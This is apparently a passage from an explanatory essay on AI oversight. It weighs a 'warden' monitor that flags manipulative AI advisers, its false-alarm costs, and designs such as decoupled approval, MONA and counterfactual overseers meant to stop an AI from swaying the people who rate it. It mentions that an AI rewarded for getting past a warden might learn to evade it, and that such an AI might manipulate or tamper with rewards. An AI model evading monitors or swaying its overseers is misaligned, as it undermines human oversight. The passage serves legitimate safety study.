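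The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people made the right decision 8.6 points less often with a warden. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden is worthwhile when more than about one adviser in five is adversarial, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 0.20. In the simulations, where the drop was 14.8 points, the threshold is about two in five. The 8.6-point figure may overstate the harm, because people who refused an honest request for file access often offered a reasonable, narrower alternative.

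Some false alarms affected people's standards as well as their beliefs. In the investment task, the warden strengthened some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and warned that an honest adviser's focus on average returns might be manipulative. An official who relied on such a warden might become more cautious about every flood plan. The adversary in this study also had no training against the warden. If developers rewarded an AI for getting past a warden, it might find a way to do so, as did the agent that learned to move its blocks a little at a time.

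### What independence costs

A verdict that takes nothing from AI cannot be better than what people can manage without AI. This limit can still be high, because the people could be a team of engineers with three months to work on the question. Arbital lists long deliberation, human assistants, powerful computers and hindsight among the resources a hypothetical overseer could use. Developers would need only occasional verdicts from such a team if a model could predict the rest. A model trained on many independent labels can also be more accurate than the people who gave them, if their errors are random. For some questions, such as the cost of a repair, the actual outcome can eventually serve as the label.

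These remedies do not work when a whole profession shares the same mistake or when a plan is too complex for any team to judge. In those cases, only help from an AI can improve the verdict, and that help is a form of influence. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that it can raise accuracy overall while lowering it on the items the AI gets wrong. A developer could therefore train on assisted verdicts and have an unassisted team check a random sample.

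The designs in between each allow some influence and block the rest. Decoupled approval lets the rated item inform or mislead the person rating it, and MONA lets the current step do the same. In amplification by imitation, the new model can't affect the label it is trained on, but the older model can.

The best argument for relying on a counterfactual, uninfluenced human is that the standard does not weaken as AI becomes more persuasive. A more capable AI may be better at swaying a real human, but the counterfactual human never encounters it, so its extra ability only helps it predict that human's verdict more accurately.

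The best argument against relying on what an uninfluenced official would say is that this official never learns what the AI has discovered, and so would be guessing about the hardest plans, where oversight matters most. If designers imagine a better-informed official, they have to decide which information to add and who presents it, which brings the influence back. Imagining that the official thinks for longer can also change the standard. Arbital's essay warns that very long reflection might alter a person's priorities, and favors asking what the overseer would say after a few hours under normal conditions. Developers can check predictions of what the official would say only in the rare cases where they consult a real person, who may have learned from AI elsewhere.

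One compromise is to take the facts from the real world and the values from the uninfluenced official. The third design in Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering does roughly this by applying the counterfactual reward function to what actually happens. The AI's river records could then change how many homes the official believes are at risk, but not how much each home counts. This works only if designers can separate facts from values, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the boundary between them may not be clean.
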